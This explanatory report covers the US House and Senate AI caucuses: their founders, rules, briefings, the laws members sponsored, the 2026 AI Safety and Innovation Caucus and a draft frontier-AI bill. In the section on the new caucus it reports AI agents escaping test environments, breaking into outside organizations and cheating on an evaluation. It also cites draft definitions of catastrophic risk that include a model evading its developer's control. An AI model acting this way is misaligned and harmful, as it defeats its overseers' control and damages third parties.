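# The House and Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucuses in the US Congress

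## What are the two AI caucuses, and what can a caucus do?

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus (House AI Caucus) and the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus (Senate AI Caucus) are groups of members of Congress who share an interest in artificial intelligence. Representatives John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, launched the House group in May 2017. Senators Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, founded the Senate group in March 2019. Both groups are bipartisan, and membership is voluntary. Another AI caucus, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, formed in the House in November 2026.

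A caucus in this sense is a voluntary group of lawmakers with a common interest. The Congressional Research Service, in *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2023), counted 820 in the Congress of 2021–22, up from five in 1971–72. Senator Mike Rounds, who succeeded Portman as co-chair of the Senate AI Caucus, lists 35 on his office's *Caucus Membership* page, including one for motorcycles and one for recreational vehicles. Caucus membership is therefore weak evidence that a lawmaker does much work on the subject.

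### Caucuses and committees

Congress does most of its formal work on bills in committees. Each standing committee covers certain subjects, and a bill's committee of jurisdiction is the one that covers its subject. That committee can hold official hearings on the bill, amend it and send it to the full chamber. Committees also oversee federal agencies and have some coercive powers. For example, the House rules for 2025–26 continue the subpoena authority of the Judiciary Committee's chair, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*.

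A caucus cannot hold an official hearing, issue a subpoena, amend a bill or send one to the floor, where the whole chamber debates and votes. Even the best-equipped kind of House caucus has "no statutory, legislative or oversight authority", according to the *Eligible Congressional Member Organizations' Handbook* (2023) from the Committee on House Administration, which regulates caucuses. Despite its name, the Senate Caucus on International Narcotics Control has the status of a standing committee. A 1985 law established it, but the AI caucuses have no such law.

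Caucus members keep all their powers as individual lawmakers, and a caucus can get proposals into law only through those powers. Members can introduce bills and vote, and those who sit on the right committee can work on a bill there. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers dislike this overlap because a lawmaker can look like both advocate and judge of the same issue. These observers also complain that caucuses compete with committees and further fragment policymaking. But a caucus can also coordinate work on a subject that falls under several committees. That argument seems fairly strong for AI, since bills on research funding, military training and government purchasing can go to different committees.

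### How a bill moves through Congress

A member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, and the chamber normally refers it to the committee of jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *From Bill to Law*. The committee often sends the bill to a subcommittee for study, hearings and revision. Most bills get no further than this stage, according to the Office of Rep. Scalise's *Legislative Process*. If the committee approves the bill, it sends the bill to the full chamber, where party leaders plan which bills come up and when. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the bill becomes law if the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

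Many bills depart from this textbook route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Two of these departures matter a good deal for AI legislation.

Companion bills are identical or substantially similar bills that lawmakers introduce separately in the House and the Senate. They let both chambers consider a proposal at the same time, though the chambers must still agree on one text. Companion bills are the obvious way for the two AI caucuses to work together, with a member of the House caucus sponsoring one bill and a member of the Senate caucus sponsoring the other.

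A must-pass bill is one that Congress has to enact, such as an annual spending bill. Such bills often attract "riders", or unrelated provisions, according to the U.S. Senate's glossary entry on the *"must pass" bill*. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, also serves as a must-pass bill. A proposal that would probably not get out of committee as a separate bill can become law as a few pages of an NDAA.

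Heinrich's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, an early bill from the Senate caucus's founders, proposed a national AI strategy and $2.2 billion of federal investment over five years. The Senate referred the standalone bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 21 May 2019, and LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* page lists it as dead with no later action. Heinrich also filed the text as an amendment to the NDAA for fiscal 2020, with Portman and Senator Brian Schatz as cosponsors, according to the Office of Sen. Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*. A modified version became law in the NDAA for fiscal 2021.

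Many of the Senate caucus's proposals also went into the annual defense bill. Portman (2023), in *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, read this as a sign of "how intertwined AI policy is with national security". Another explanation is that the defense bill, unlike most bills, passes every year.

### What the House rules allow

The House lets a caucus register as a Congressional Member Organization (CMO). A registered caucus gets a few small conveniences, such as internal House mail and a postbox, and its members can use some of their own offices' resources for the group.

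To register a congressional member organization (CMO), organizers write to the Committee on House Administration on official letterhead, giving the group's name, statement of purpose, officers and contact details for the responsible staff. The committee approves the request and lists the group. At least one officer must be a member of the House, though senators may join. Registration lasts for one two-year Congress, so every CMO has to apply again after each House election, according to the committee's *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations* page.

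Even a registered caucus has no legal identity, no budget and no power to employ anyone. The House gives it no office space. It may not run a separate website, send mail at public expense or spend official funds on stationery. Neither the caucus nor its members may accept money, goods or services from private individuals or organizations to support it, though members may spend their own money. Staff in members' personal offices can help with caucus work, but they remain employees of those offices. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2021) describes such a caucus as an extension of its members' offices.

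A larger CMO can apply for "eligible" status, which gives it a dedicated House account into which members can transfer money for shared staff. Under the 2023 handbook, a group qualifies only if at least 30 members helped pay for shared staff in the previous Congress. Just 11 groups had this status in 2021–22.

House caucuses once had far more resources. The Democratic Study Group, which liberal and moderate Democrats set up in 1959, had paid staff who wrote briefings on upcoming votes. By 1977, 37 percent of House members and 66 percent of legislative assistants told a House commission that they relied heavily on its material. Republicans subscribed too. The House began to regulate such staffed groups in 1979, after complaints that they escaped its ethics rules, and abolished the category in 1995, when it created CMOs. The study group's readership is good evidence that a caucus with no formal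 power can still matter a great deal by informing people, although the group had an office and researchers, which an ordinary CMO lacks.

The Senate has no register of caucuses and has never written separate regulations for them. Only the rules that bind each senator individually apply. The Senate AI Caucus therefore exists by its members' own declaration, and its web page is on Senator Heinrich's office website.

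### Delaney, Olson and the House caucus

NPR (2017) reported that the House caucus began in May 2017, but the launch announcement, the Office of Rep. John Delaney's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, states that Delaney "first founded" it in 2015. The registration rule probably explains the difference. A caucus founded in 2015 would have lapsed with the 114th Congress at the start of 2017, and Delaney would have had to set it up again for the 115th, this time with Olson as co-chair. The present caucus descends from the 2017 launch.

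Delaney started the caucus because he thought Congress was not paying attention. People in business, universities and nonprofits were "obsessed" with the pace of innovation, he told NPR, and "we spend very little time on that here in Congress." He compared AI's likely effect to the internal combustion engine's or the semiconductor's. He took the worry about lost jobs seriously but expected innovation to create more jobs than it destroyed. He thought the first step was to hear from people building the technology and experts modelling its effects. He also wanted federal departments to report on how AI would affect their fields over the next five, 10 and 25 years.

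Olson was more concerned with correcting misconceptions about AI. He said his generation heard "AI" and thought of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and that colleagues needed to learn what the technology was. When NPR asked about Elon Musk's warnings, Olson answered that AI taking over the world "won't happen". Delaney did not rule out disaster as firmly, but he argued that people would have a thousand chances to intervene first, through programming, transparency and rules that industry and government made together. The caucus therefore began partly as a response to alarm about AI, and neither founder was asking for strict regulation.

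The caucus's motto was "Educate then Legislate", which Olson quoted in *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, from his office, as their two years together came to an end. By October 2017 Delaney and Olson were already working on a bill, the Future of AI Act, though it too was about learning, since it would have created a federal committee to study AI and advise the government.

### Heinrich, Portman and the Senate caucus

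The Senate followed with its own caucus on 13 March 2019, as Aviation Week's *Two U.S. Senators Create Artificial Intelligence Caucus* confirms. A month earlier, the White House had launched the American AI Initiative, directing federal agencies to prioritize AI research and development. MeriTalk reported that the founders meant the caucus to complement the initiative and to connect members of Congress and their staff with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch.

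Heinrich wanted policymakers to strike a balance that would let academia, industry, federal agencies and the national laboratories develop AI for the benefit of society. His state, New Mexico, has two of the largest of those laboratories. Portman called AI "a mix of promise and pitfall". In 2023 he gave another reason for the caucus, writing that he and Heinrich had seen a "need for in-house expertise and leadership in the Senate". Without it, he wrote, other countries might build and exploit the technology first, and democratic accountability would erode at home.

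The two caucuses' mission statements overlap but differ in emphasis. The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus in the House still uses its 2017 wording almost unchanged. It exists to inform policymakers about AI's technological, economic and social impacts, and to ensure that rapid innovation "benefits Americans as fully as possible". According to the *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page from the Office of Sen. Martin Heinrich, the Senate caucus "works to develop smart policy that balances AI's risks and rewards". Its aims are a competitive American economy and the maintenance of ethical standards.

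By their own statements, the House caucus focuses on education and the Senate caucus on policy. The Senate statement also mentions risks and ethics, while the House statement uses only the neutral word "impacts". In practice their work overlapped. House members began drafting bills within months, and senators spent plenty of time listening to experts. But Heinrich and Portman pursued legislation sooner and more systematically, which is consistent with their statement.

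### Briefings and forums

Most often, a caucus arranges for experts to speak with lawmakers and their staff. The House caucus took part in a briefing that IBM hosted on 28 June 2017, soon after the caucus launched. On 21 September 2023, it held a panel on real-world uses of AI with Tom Siebel, chief executive of the software company C3 AI, who called for "straightforward legislation" to keep AI safe, according to Akin Gump's *Congressional AI Caucus Convenes Panel on Advancing AI* (2023). Heinrich's office says the Senate caucus regularly holds conversations with members and staff about developments in AI.

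Representative Jerry McNerney, the California Democrat who succeeded Delaney as co-chair, said in about 2019 that House AI Caucus meetings drew around 15 members of Congress on average, with staff "packed shoulder to shoulder", even on days when most people were leaving for their districts. He added in GovCIO's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs* that most caucus meetings are thinly attended. Fifteen is a small share of the House's 435 members, but the staff turnout may matter more because staff do much of the drafting.

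The House caucus's most ambitious programme was AI Across America, a series of forums outside Washington on how communities around the country could get AI education, training and research. The caucus announced the series in March 2022 in partnership with SeedAI, a nonprofit that works to spread access to AI tools and jobs. Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI co-hosted the first forum, in the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 June 2022. TheBridge, a network for people in technology and politics, advertised off-the-record sessions on five subjects, including equity, the testing of AI systems and the use of AI in the public sector. The list of participants included Google, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Amazon's cloud business, the group Black in AI and an arts college.

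Further forums followed in Chicago, Houston and Washington, according to *Written Comments*, which SeedAI's founder, Austin Carson, submitted to a Senate forum in 2023. At the Houston event, local leaders were to work out how to use new federal programmes to bring investment and AI jobs to the city, according to *Now is the time to plan for the future*, an InnovationMap column by Carson and Representative Michael McCaul, then a vice chair of the caucus. The programmes included those of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. SeedAI brought companies, universities and officials together, while the caucus explained the technology and lent its members' standing. This division of labour is unsurprising, since SeedAI has paid staff and the caucus may have none.

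In 2023, SeedAI and the caucus also planned a public test of AI models with the White House science office, the National Science Foundation and several groups of security experts. At DEF CON, a large hacker convention, thousands of people probed language models from various companies for bias, possible harms and security holes. SeedAI had tried out the format that March with community college students from Houston.

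Arrangements like these invite the common complaint that caucuses give special interests undue attention. The Wilson Center's *Austin Carson* biography shows that Carson was McCaul's legislative director before he set up Nvidia's government affairs office in Washington. Companies that sell AI also supplied many of the speakers and guests. None of this appears to break House rules, and a group that wants to learn how AI works can hardly avoid the people who build it. But much of what lawmakers heard at these events came from firms with a stake in the laws they might write.

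## Who has led and joined the caucuses, and why did the House add another in 2026?

Nine representatives have chaired the House AI Caucus since 2017, and three senators have chaired the Senate AI Caucus since 2019. In every Congress, each caucus has had equal numbers of Democratic and Republican chairs.

| Congress | House AI Caucus | Senate AI Caucus |
|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | John Delaney (D-MD), Pete Olson (R-TX) | Not yet founded |
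| 116th (2019–20) | Jerry McNerney (D-CA), Pete Olson (R-TX) | Martin Heinrich (D-NM), Rob Portman (R-OH) |
| 117th (2021–22) | Jerry McNerney (D-CA), Anthony Gonzalez (R-OH); vice chairs Anna Eshoo (D-CA), Michael McCaul (R-TX) | Martin Heinrich (D-NM), Rob Portman (R-OH) |
| 118th (2023–24) | Anna Eshoo (D-CA), Michael McCaul (R-TX); vice chairs Don Beyer (D-VA), Jay Obernolte (R-CA) | Martin Heinrich (D-NM), Mike Rounds (R-SD) |
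| 119th (2025–26) | Don Beyer (D-VA), Doris Matsui (D-CA), Michael McCaul (R-TX), Jay Obernolte (R-CA) | Martin Heinrich (D-NM), Mike Rounds (R-SD) |

### How the leadership changed hands

Delaney left the House at the start of 2019, and McNerney replaced him as co-chair with Olson. The Committee on House Administration's register of caucuses, *Congressional Member Organizations*, lists both as chairs for the Congress that began that year. Olson left two years later, and Gonzalez succeeded him. Gonzalez and McNerney then added Eshoo and McCaul as vice chairs, which the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus announced when it started its AI Across America forums.

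The vice chairs became the next chairs. McNerney and Gonzalez left Congress in January 2023, and by that April Eshoo and McCaul were the chairs, according to the Committee on House Administration's *118th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2023). Beyer and Obernolte became the new vice chairs. *AI Caucus introduces legislation to ‘spur groundbreaking scientific research’* (Barnabi, 2023) named the four as the caucus's leadership. After Eshoo retired in January 2025, Beyer and Obernolte became chairs alongside McCaul, who stayed, and Matsui, who had not been a vice chair. These four were still the chairs in February 2026, according to the Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2026).

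The Senate caucus has changed co-chairs only once, when Rounds replaced Portman, who retired from the Senate in January 2023. Heinrich has been co-chair from the start. None of the six former chairs of the two caucuses stayed in Congress after giving up the post. Members don't seem to compete much for these jobs, which is to be expected because the jobs carry no formal power.

The AI caucus is missing from the House's 2021–22 register, both in the June 2021 edition, the Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2021), and in a copy from September 2022. Probably nobody renewed its registration. The caucus still had two chairs and two vice chairs in that Congress and held the first of its forums outside Washington, so registration evidently makes little difference to what a caucus can do.

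Six of the nine House chairs have come from California or Texas, which both have large technology industries. That probably makes the chairs more knowledgeable about AI and more interested in it, but it also means that many of them have represented people who work for AI companies or their suppliers.

### Who belongs to them

The Senate caucus had eight members in January 2021, according to Nextgov's *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus* (2021). Portman wanted more, and a Senate aide promised another membership drive early in the new Congress. By February 2024 the caucus had 17, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* (2024).

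The Office of Sen. Martin Heinrich also lists 17 members, 10 Democrats and seven Republicans. The list is only partly up to date. It includes Jon Husted of Ohio, who became a senator in January 2025, but also two Republicans who left the Senate that month, Mike Braun of Indiana and Mitt Romney of Utah. Without them, the list has 10 Democrats and five Republicans, which is less balanced than the caucus's pair of chairs would suggest.

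Several of these senators sit on committees that matter for AI bills. Rounds, Joni Ernst of Iowa, Mark Kelly of Arizona, Gary Peters of Michigan and Jacky Rosen of Nevada are on the Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the NDAA. Peters and Rosen are also on the Commerce Committee, along with Todd Young of Indiana, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and others. That committee received Heinrich's AI bill in 2019.

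The House caucus does not publish a membership list. The Committee on House Administration records only each caucus's officers and leaves the caucus to keep its own roll, and the AI caucus's website names only its four chairs. Other sources identify a few more members. Axios (2018) interviewed Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, as a member, and DLA Piper identified Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as a member in 2024. These sources are not enough to determine the caucus's size or its party balance beyond the chairs.

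Among those chairs, Obernolte and Matsui sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the House's technology legislation. Beyer sits on Ways and Means, which mainly handles taxes.

### Where the parties diverged

The early leaders saw AI as a nonpartisan issue. "It is an American issue," Olson told an audience in about 2019, according to GovCIO. In January 2021, Portman told Nextgov that "there is no Republican or Democratic position on AI". The Senate aide called AI "the last great non-partisan, or even trans-partisan issue" and did not expect the consensus to go away.

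This was true of the caucus's work at the time. Its early laws funded research and ordered studies, and they imposed few burdens on companies that sold AI. Competition with China gave both parties another reason to support these laws. The aide said nearly everyone in Congress had by then recognized the challenge from China.

Members found it harder to agree on whether to restrict AI companies and whether states could do so. In July 2025 the House caucus's Democrats issued their own statement against President Trump's AI Action Plan. In December Trump signed an executive order targeting state regulations on AI. Beyer called the order "an attempt to kill responsible safety reforms passed by states" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump’s AI Order*, 2025). He argued that Congress had been slow and that states were wise to act in its place. He spoke only for himself,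 but his office put his caucus title in the headline, so readers could easily have taken this for the view of the bipartisan caucus.

Beyer served on a House task force on AI in 2024, when "there was a real bipartisan push to do something", he told a reporter for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. The headline called the results of the reporter's later survey of Congress "strikingly partisan".

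Democrats disagree with each other too. Some want to protect workers, challenge technology billionaires and oppose data centers, while others prefer a friendlier approach to innovation, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Advocacy groups complained to House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries that the leaders of his new AI policy commission had deep ties to large technology companies. Those leaders included Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. The Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* described a related split between Democrats who would compromise on legislation and those who want sweeping regulation.

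### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

By the autumn of 2026, some members of both parties wanted to move faster. On 16 September, Beyer and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act immediately, according to her office's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). On 19 November, Beyer launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

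The founders pointed to a series of security incidents in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). In July, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. No human had told it to do this. Anthropic disclosed three more incidents, in which its models escaped testing environments during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorized access to outside organizations.

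The 2026 incidents are good examples for the founders' purpose. Earlier arguments about losing control of AI often relied on hypothetical cases, which Olson could easily dismiss in 2017. The incidents fell far short of a takeover, but real systems broke into real organizations, and two leading developers were responsible.

The founders also worried about deliberate misuse. They argued in a one-page summary that AI tools had greatly reduced the skill needed for cyberattacks (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Public opinion was on their side. Smalley reported midterm polling in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI (Newsweek, 2026, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*).

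The new caucus has five tasks:

- develop AI safety bills and endorse existing bipartisan ones
- bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and staff soon after a serious AI incident, and look for possible policy responses
- keep congressional offices informed and put them in touch with outside experts
- raise public awareness of AI safety through statements, opinion articles and press events
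- help shape federal AI safety policy, including by giving members outside the committees of jurisdiction a way to contribute

The third task is close to what the House AI Caucus has done since 2017, and the second is a faster version of the same work. The first and fourth are new, because the older caucus's mission statement includes nothing about endorsing bills or campaigning. Beyer, who now co-chairs both groups, has drawn the same contrast, describing the older caucus as educational. Having a separate group also avoids a conflict within the House AI Caucus, where members who joined to learn about the technology might object or leave if it began endorsing safety bills.

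The fifth task probably matters to the founders personally. Two of the three co-chairs, Moran and Beyer, sit on Ways and Means and spend their committee time mainly on taxes.

Whitesides' office named 26 founding members besides the three co-chairs, and seven of the 26 are Republicans. Counting the co-chairs, the caucus started with 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. Smalley thought seven Republicans was a notable number because the White House has firmly opposed regulating AI. That seems right, since these Republicans joined a cause that their own president resists. Two of the three co-chairs are Democrats, whereas the older caucus split its chairs equally between the parties. Three of the eight Republicans are from Utah, which has only four House seats, and 10 of the 29 members are from California.

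Many of the members have worked on AI before. Obernolte and Matsui joined, so McCaul is the only chair of the older caucus not on the founding list. Eight of the 24 members of the 2024 task force also joined. Six of the eight are Democrats, although the task force was evenly split between the parties.

The members also disagree about how far to go in regulating AI. Lieu, Gottheimer and Foushee, whose links to industry drew the complaints to Jeffries, are members alongside Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The founders have sought positions that all members can support. Whitesides rejected what he called a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI, and all three founders promised to protect innovation. This position is much less restrictive than that of Senator Bernie Sanders, who has called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.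 "Targeted" guardrails are easy to support in general, but members will learn how much they agree when they choose which bills to endorse.

Some lawmakers doubt that a caucus like this one is the right tool. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a joint House and Senate committee on AI safety, Newsweek reported. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Congress could give such a committee formal powers that no caucus has. But both chambers would have to agree to create it, whereas three representatives could start a caucus on their own.

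Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, argues more basically that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and fund politicians through political action committees. He doesn't think Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it". Massie was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, not to the caucus, but his criticism is relevant because the caucus plans to rely on AI developers for some of its briefings. After an incident, the developer often knows the most about what happened, but it also has the most to lose from a strict response. The caucus also plans to invite independent experts and officials to the same briefings, which should help somewhat.

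### Departures in January 2027

McCaul did not seek re-election in 2026 and will leave Congress in January 2027. He is the House AI Caucus's longest-serving current leader and was a vice chair before he became co-chair in 2023.

The Senate caucus faces a bigger change. Ernst, Peters and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, are all retiring. Braun and Romney have already left, so at most three of the seven Republicans on Heinrich's list can remain: Husted, Rounds and Young. As many as nine of the 10 Democrats could stay. The caucus will need to recruit more Republicans for its membership, as well as its chairs, to be bipartisan.

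To have CMO status, both House caucuses will also have to register again in January, when the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus will be about six weeks old.

Democrats will take the majority in both chambers in January, according to Newsweek. This should help the new caucus in the House, where the majority party chairs the committees and largely decides which bills reach the floor. Beyer wants an AI safety bill on the president's desk in the first half of 2027, which is a very ambitious schedule. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support there. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

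## Which laws and joint bills came from caucus members?

Caucus members sponsored at least eight AI bills that became law between December 2019 and October 2022, though the Senate caucus counts 15. These laws support research, order studies, train federal staff and set rules for the government's own use of AI. None of the eight regulates the companies that build AI, but some of the caucuses' leaders drafted bills in 2026 that would do so.

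### The FUTURE of AI Act

Caucus leaders introduced their first joint House and Senate bill before the Senate had an AI caucus. On 12 December 2017, Delaney and Olson introduced the FUTURE of AI Act with Democratic senators Maria Cantwell of Washington and Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Republican senator Todd Young of Indiana. The name stood for "Fundamentally Understanding the Usability and Realistic Evolution" of AI. According to the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus's announcement, the bill would have created an advisory committee to study AI's economic opportunities and its effects on American life.

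Neither chamber voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019. But Congress set up a similar advisory committee in the NDAA for fiscal 2021. Young later joined the Senate caucus and now leads its bill on research computing.

### Are there really 15 laws?

Sen. Martin Heinrich's office credits the Senate caucus with 15 bills that became law but names only five of them. In his 2023 statement, Portman adds the AI Training Act and two bills on military training, the Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act and the AI for the Military Act. Neither he nor Heinrich's office identifies the other seven. The table covers six of the eight named bills.

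| Bill | Senate sponsors | House counterpart | Law that carried it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Initiative Act | Heinrich, Portman, Schatz | National AI Initiative Act (Johnson, Lucas) | NDAA for fiscal 2021 | Coordinates and expands federal AI research |
| NAIRR Task Force Act | Portman, Heinrich | Same title (Eshoo, Gonzalez, Sherrill) | NDAA for fiscal 2021 | Had experts plan a shared national research resource |
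| AI in Government Act | Schatz, Gardner, Portman, Harris | Same title (McNerney) | Spending package of December 2020 | Set the first rules for agencies' own use of AI and created a center to help them |
| Deepfake Report Act | Portman, Heinrich and others | Same title (Kilmer) | NDAA for fiscal 2021 | Has the Department of Homeland Security assess the threat from deepfakes each year |
| AI for the Armed Forces Act | Portman, Heinrich | Unclear | NDAA for fiscal 2021 | Put recommendations on military AI training into law |
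| AI Training Act | Peters, Portman | House passed the Senate bill | None: passed on its own in October 2022 | Trains federal purchasing staff to buy safe, good-quality AI |

Portman told Nextgov in January 2021 that eight of the bills had become law in 2020. The five that Heinrich's office names fit that period, which leaves three unnamed. The four in the NDAA technically became law on 1 January 2021, when the Senate finished overriding President Trump's veto.

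The total of 15 is plausible but generous. A bill seems to count if some version of its text, even a short one, ended up in a law. The AI for the Armed Forces Act, for example, became two sections of an enormous defense law.

### Why most of them passed inside larger bills

Seven of the eight named bills became law as parts of must-pass bills, and the eighth, the AI Training Act, passed on its own. Six of the seven went into the NDAAs for fiscal 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the AI in Government Act went into a spending package that also included COVID-19 relief.

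A Senate aide told Nextgov that this was partly a "symptom of gridlock". The aide also thought the defense bill was an appropriate place for many of the proposals because they had a national security component. The three bills on military training clearly did. Gridlock is probably the better explanation for bills like the Deepfake Report Act, which gave work to a civilian department and deliberately went beyond an earlier study limited to the military.

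Bills that won committee approval often did not become law. Portman and Peters also proposed a Deepfake Task Force Act to develop standards for tracing where digital content comes from. A Senate committee approved it twice with bipartisan support, but it had not become law when Portman wrote his statement in 2023.

### Who deserves the credit?

Several others can plausibly share credit for the AI Initiative Act with its three Senate sponsors. In 2020 the leaders of the House Science Committee, Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, introduced their own National AI Initiative Act, and the final law has the House bill's title. The Senate aide said the caucus "really worked hand-in-hand" with the committee over many months. The White House also played a part, since the law essentially put Trump's existing American AI Initiative into statute.

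Other bills drew on proposals from the National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that Congress created in 2018 to recommend policy on AI and defense. These proposals led to the AI for the Armed Forces Act and to the NAIRR, the shared pool of computing power and data for researchers.

McNerney, then co-chair of the House caucus, sponsored the House version of the AI in Government Act. Eshoo and Gonzalez, who both later became co-chairs, sponsored the House version of the NAIRR bill.

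The Senate caucus probably mattered least for the AI Initiative Act, which had powerful backers elsewhere, and more for smaller bills that few others were pushing. The aide said staff spent "hundreds of hours" on the AI bills in 2020. A caucus can give a few senators and their staff a reason to keep working on a subject that most of their colleagues ignore.

Portman wrote in 2023 that the laws from his time as co-chair "mostly just laid the groundwork" for understanding AI and setting out how the government itself would use it. The eight named laws fit that description. Four deal with training for soldiers or civil servants, two with research, one with a recurring study and one with agencies' use of AI.

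### The NAIRR, from idea to unfinished law

The NAIRR shows how far this approach can take a proposal and where it can stall. Technology companies have the expensive computers needed to train and study large AI models, but most universities don't. The commission therefore proposed a national resource that researchers could share. Portman called it a "national cloud computer" and hoped it would especially help researchers "in the middle of the country." More than a dozen organizations, including Stanford University and Google, supported the bill to plan it.

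The 2020 bill only created a task force, with members from government, universities and companies, to plan how to build, govern and sustain the resource. The task force's final report in January 2023 estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of the money would pay for computing, data and other resources for researchers.

President Biden ordered a pilot in October 2023, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it in January 2024. It involves 13 federal agencies and 28 nongovernmental partners, according to Legis1. Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, but an NSF spokesman said that year that the pilot was still running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

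The CREATE AI Act would make the NAIRR permanent. Leaders of both caucuses introduced it in July 2023. Heinrich and Rounds sponsored the Senate bill with Young and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, while Eshoo, McCaul, Beyer and Obernolte sponsored the House bill. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Senate bill in July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved the House bill that September. Neither full chamber voted on its bill, so both bills lapsed in January 2025.

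Obernolte and Beyer introduced the current House bill, H.R. 2385, on 26 March 2025. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists 35 sponsors (26 Democrats and nine Republicans). They include Matsui but not McCaul, who helped lead the 2023 version.

The Senate bill, S. 4441, came more than a year later, on 29 April 2026. Young is its lead sponsor, with Heinrich, Booker, Rounds, Jon Husted and Chuck Schumer. It would give the NSF a year to establish the resource, according to BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026). Researchers, teachers and students at American universities could use it, as could nonprofits, government bodies and small businesses that have received federal funding. The NSF could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier.

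The sponsors support the bill for different reasons. Young said in a statement quoted by FedScoop that the United States could not give up its lead to China. Booker wanted to stop a few large companies from shaping AI research by themselves. The bill can serve both aims, which is a large part of its appeal to both parties.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved the House bill 29–0, after adopting a technical rewrite from Obernolte and an amendment from Foushee to make the NAIRR's resources work together. It also approved nine other bills at the same session, most of them about AI. But by 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

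LegiScan lists no action on the House bill since the committee vote, and BillTrack50 lists none on the Senate bill since the day it was introduced. The CREATE AI Act will lapse again in January 2027 unless Congress passes it in the last weeks of 2026.

The bill has not passed, though it has little opposition and Beyer has called it "wildly bipartisan". He said in 2025 that AI bills from the previous Congress had not received a House vote "for strange but real reasons", and that a government funding bill and Trump's large budget bill had since taken up the chamber's attention, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs*. The pilot may also have weakened the bill's chances, because it already gives researchers some access and makes delay less painful, while a permanent NAIRR would need years of funding.

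### Rules for private developers

Portman predicted in 2023 that Congress would turn to debating whether to regulate AI beyond existing law. He opposed a single regulator for all AI and wanted lawmakers to show first that existing agencies lacked the powers they needed. But he accepted that the most advanced systems might need something new.

Obernolte and Trahan released the most detailed early attempt, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft meant to gather comments before they introduced a bill. It covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research, including the NAIRR, and its first part dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

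Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that trained one counted as a "frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the year before, and as a "large" one above $500 million. A "catastrophic risk" was a foreseeable and material risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways:

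- by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The draft included transparency rules, whistleblower protections and audits by licensed independent organizations. The auditors would judge, among other things, whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard is flexible, but it leaves a lot to the auditor's judgment, because people disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

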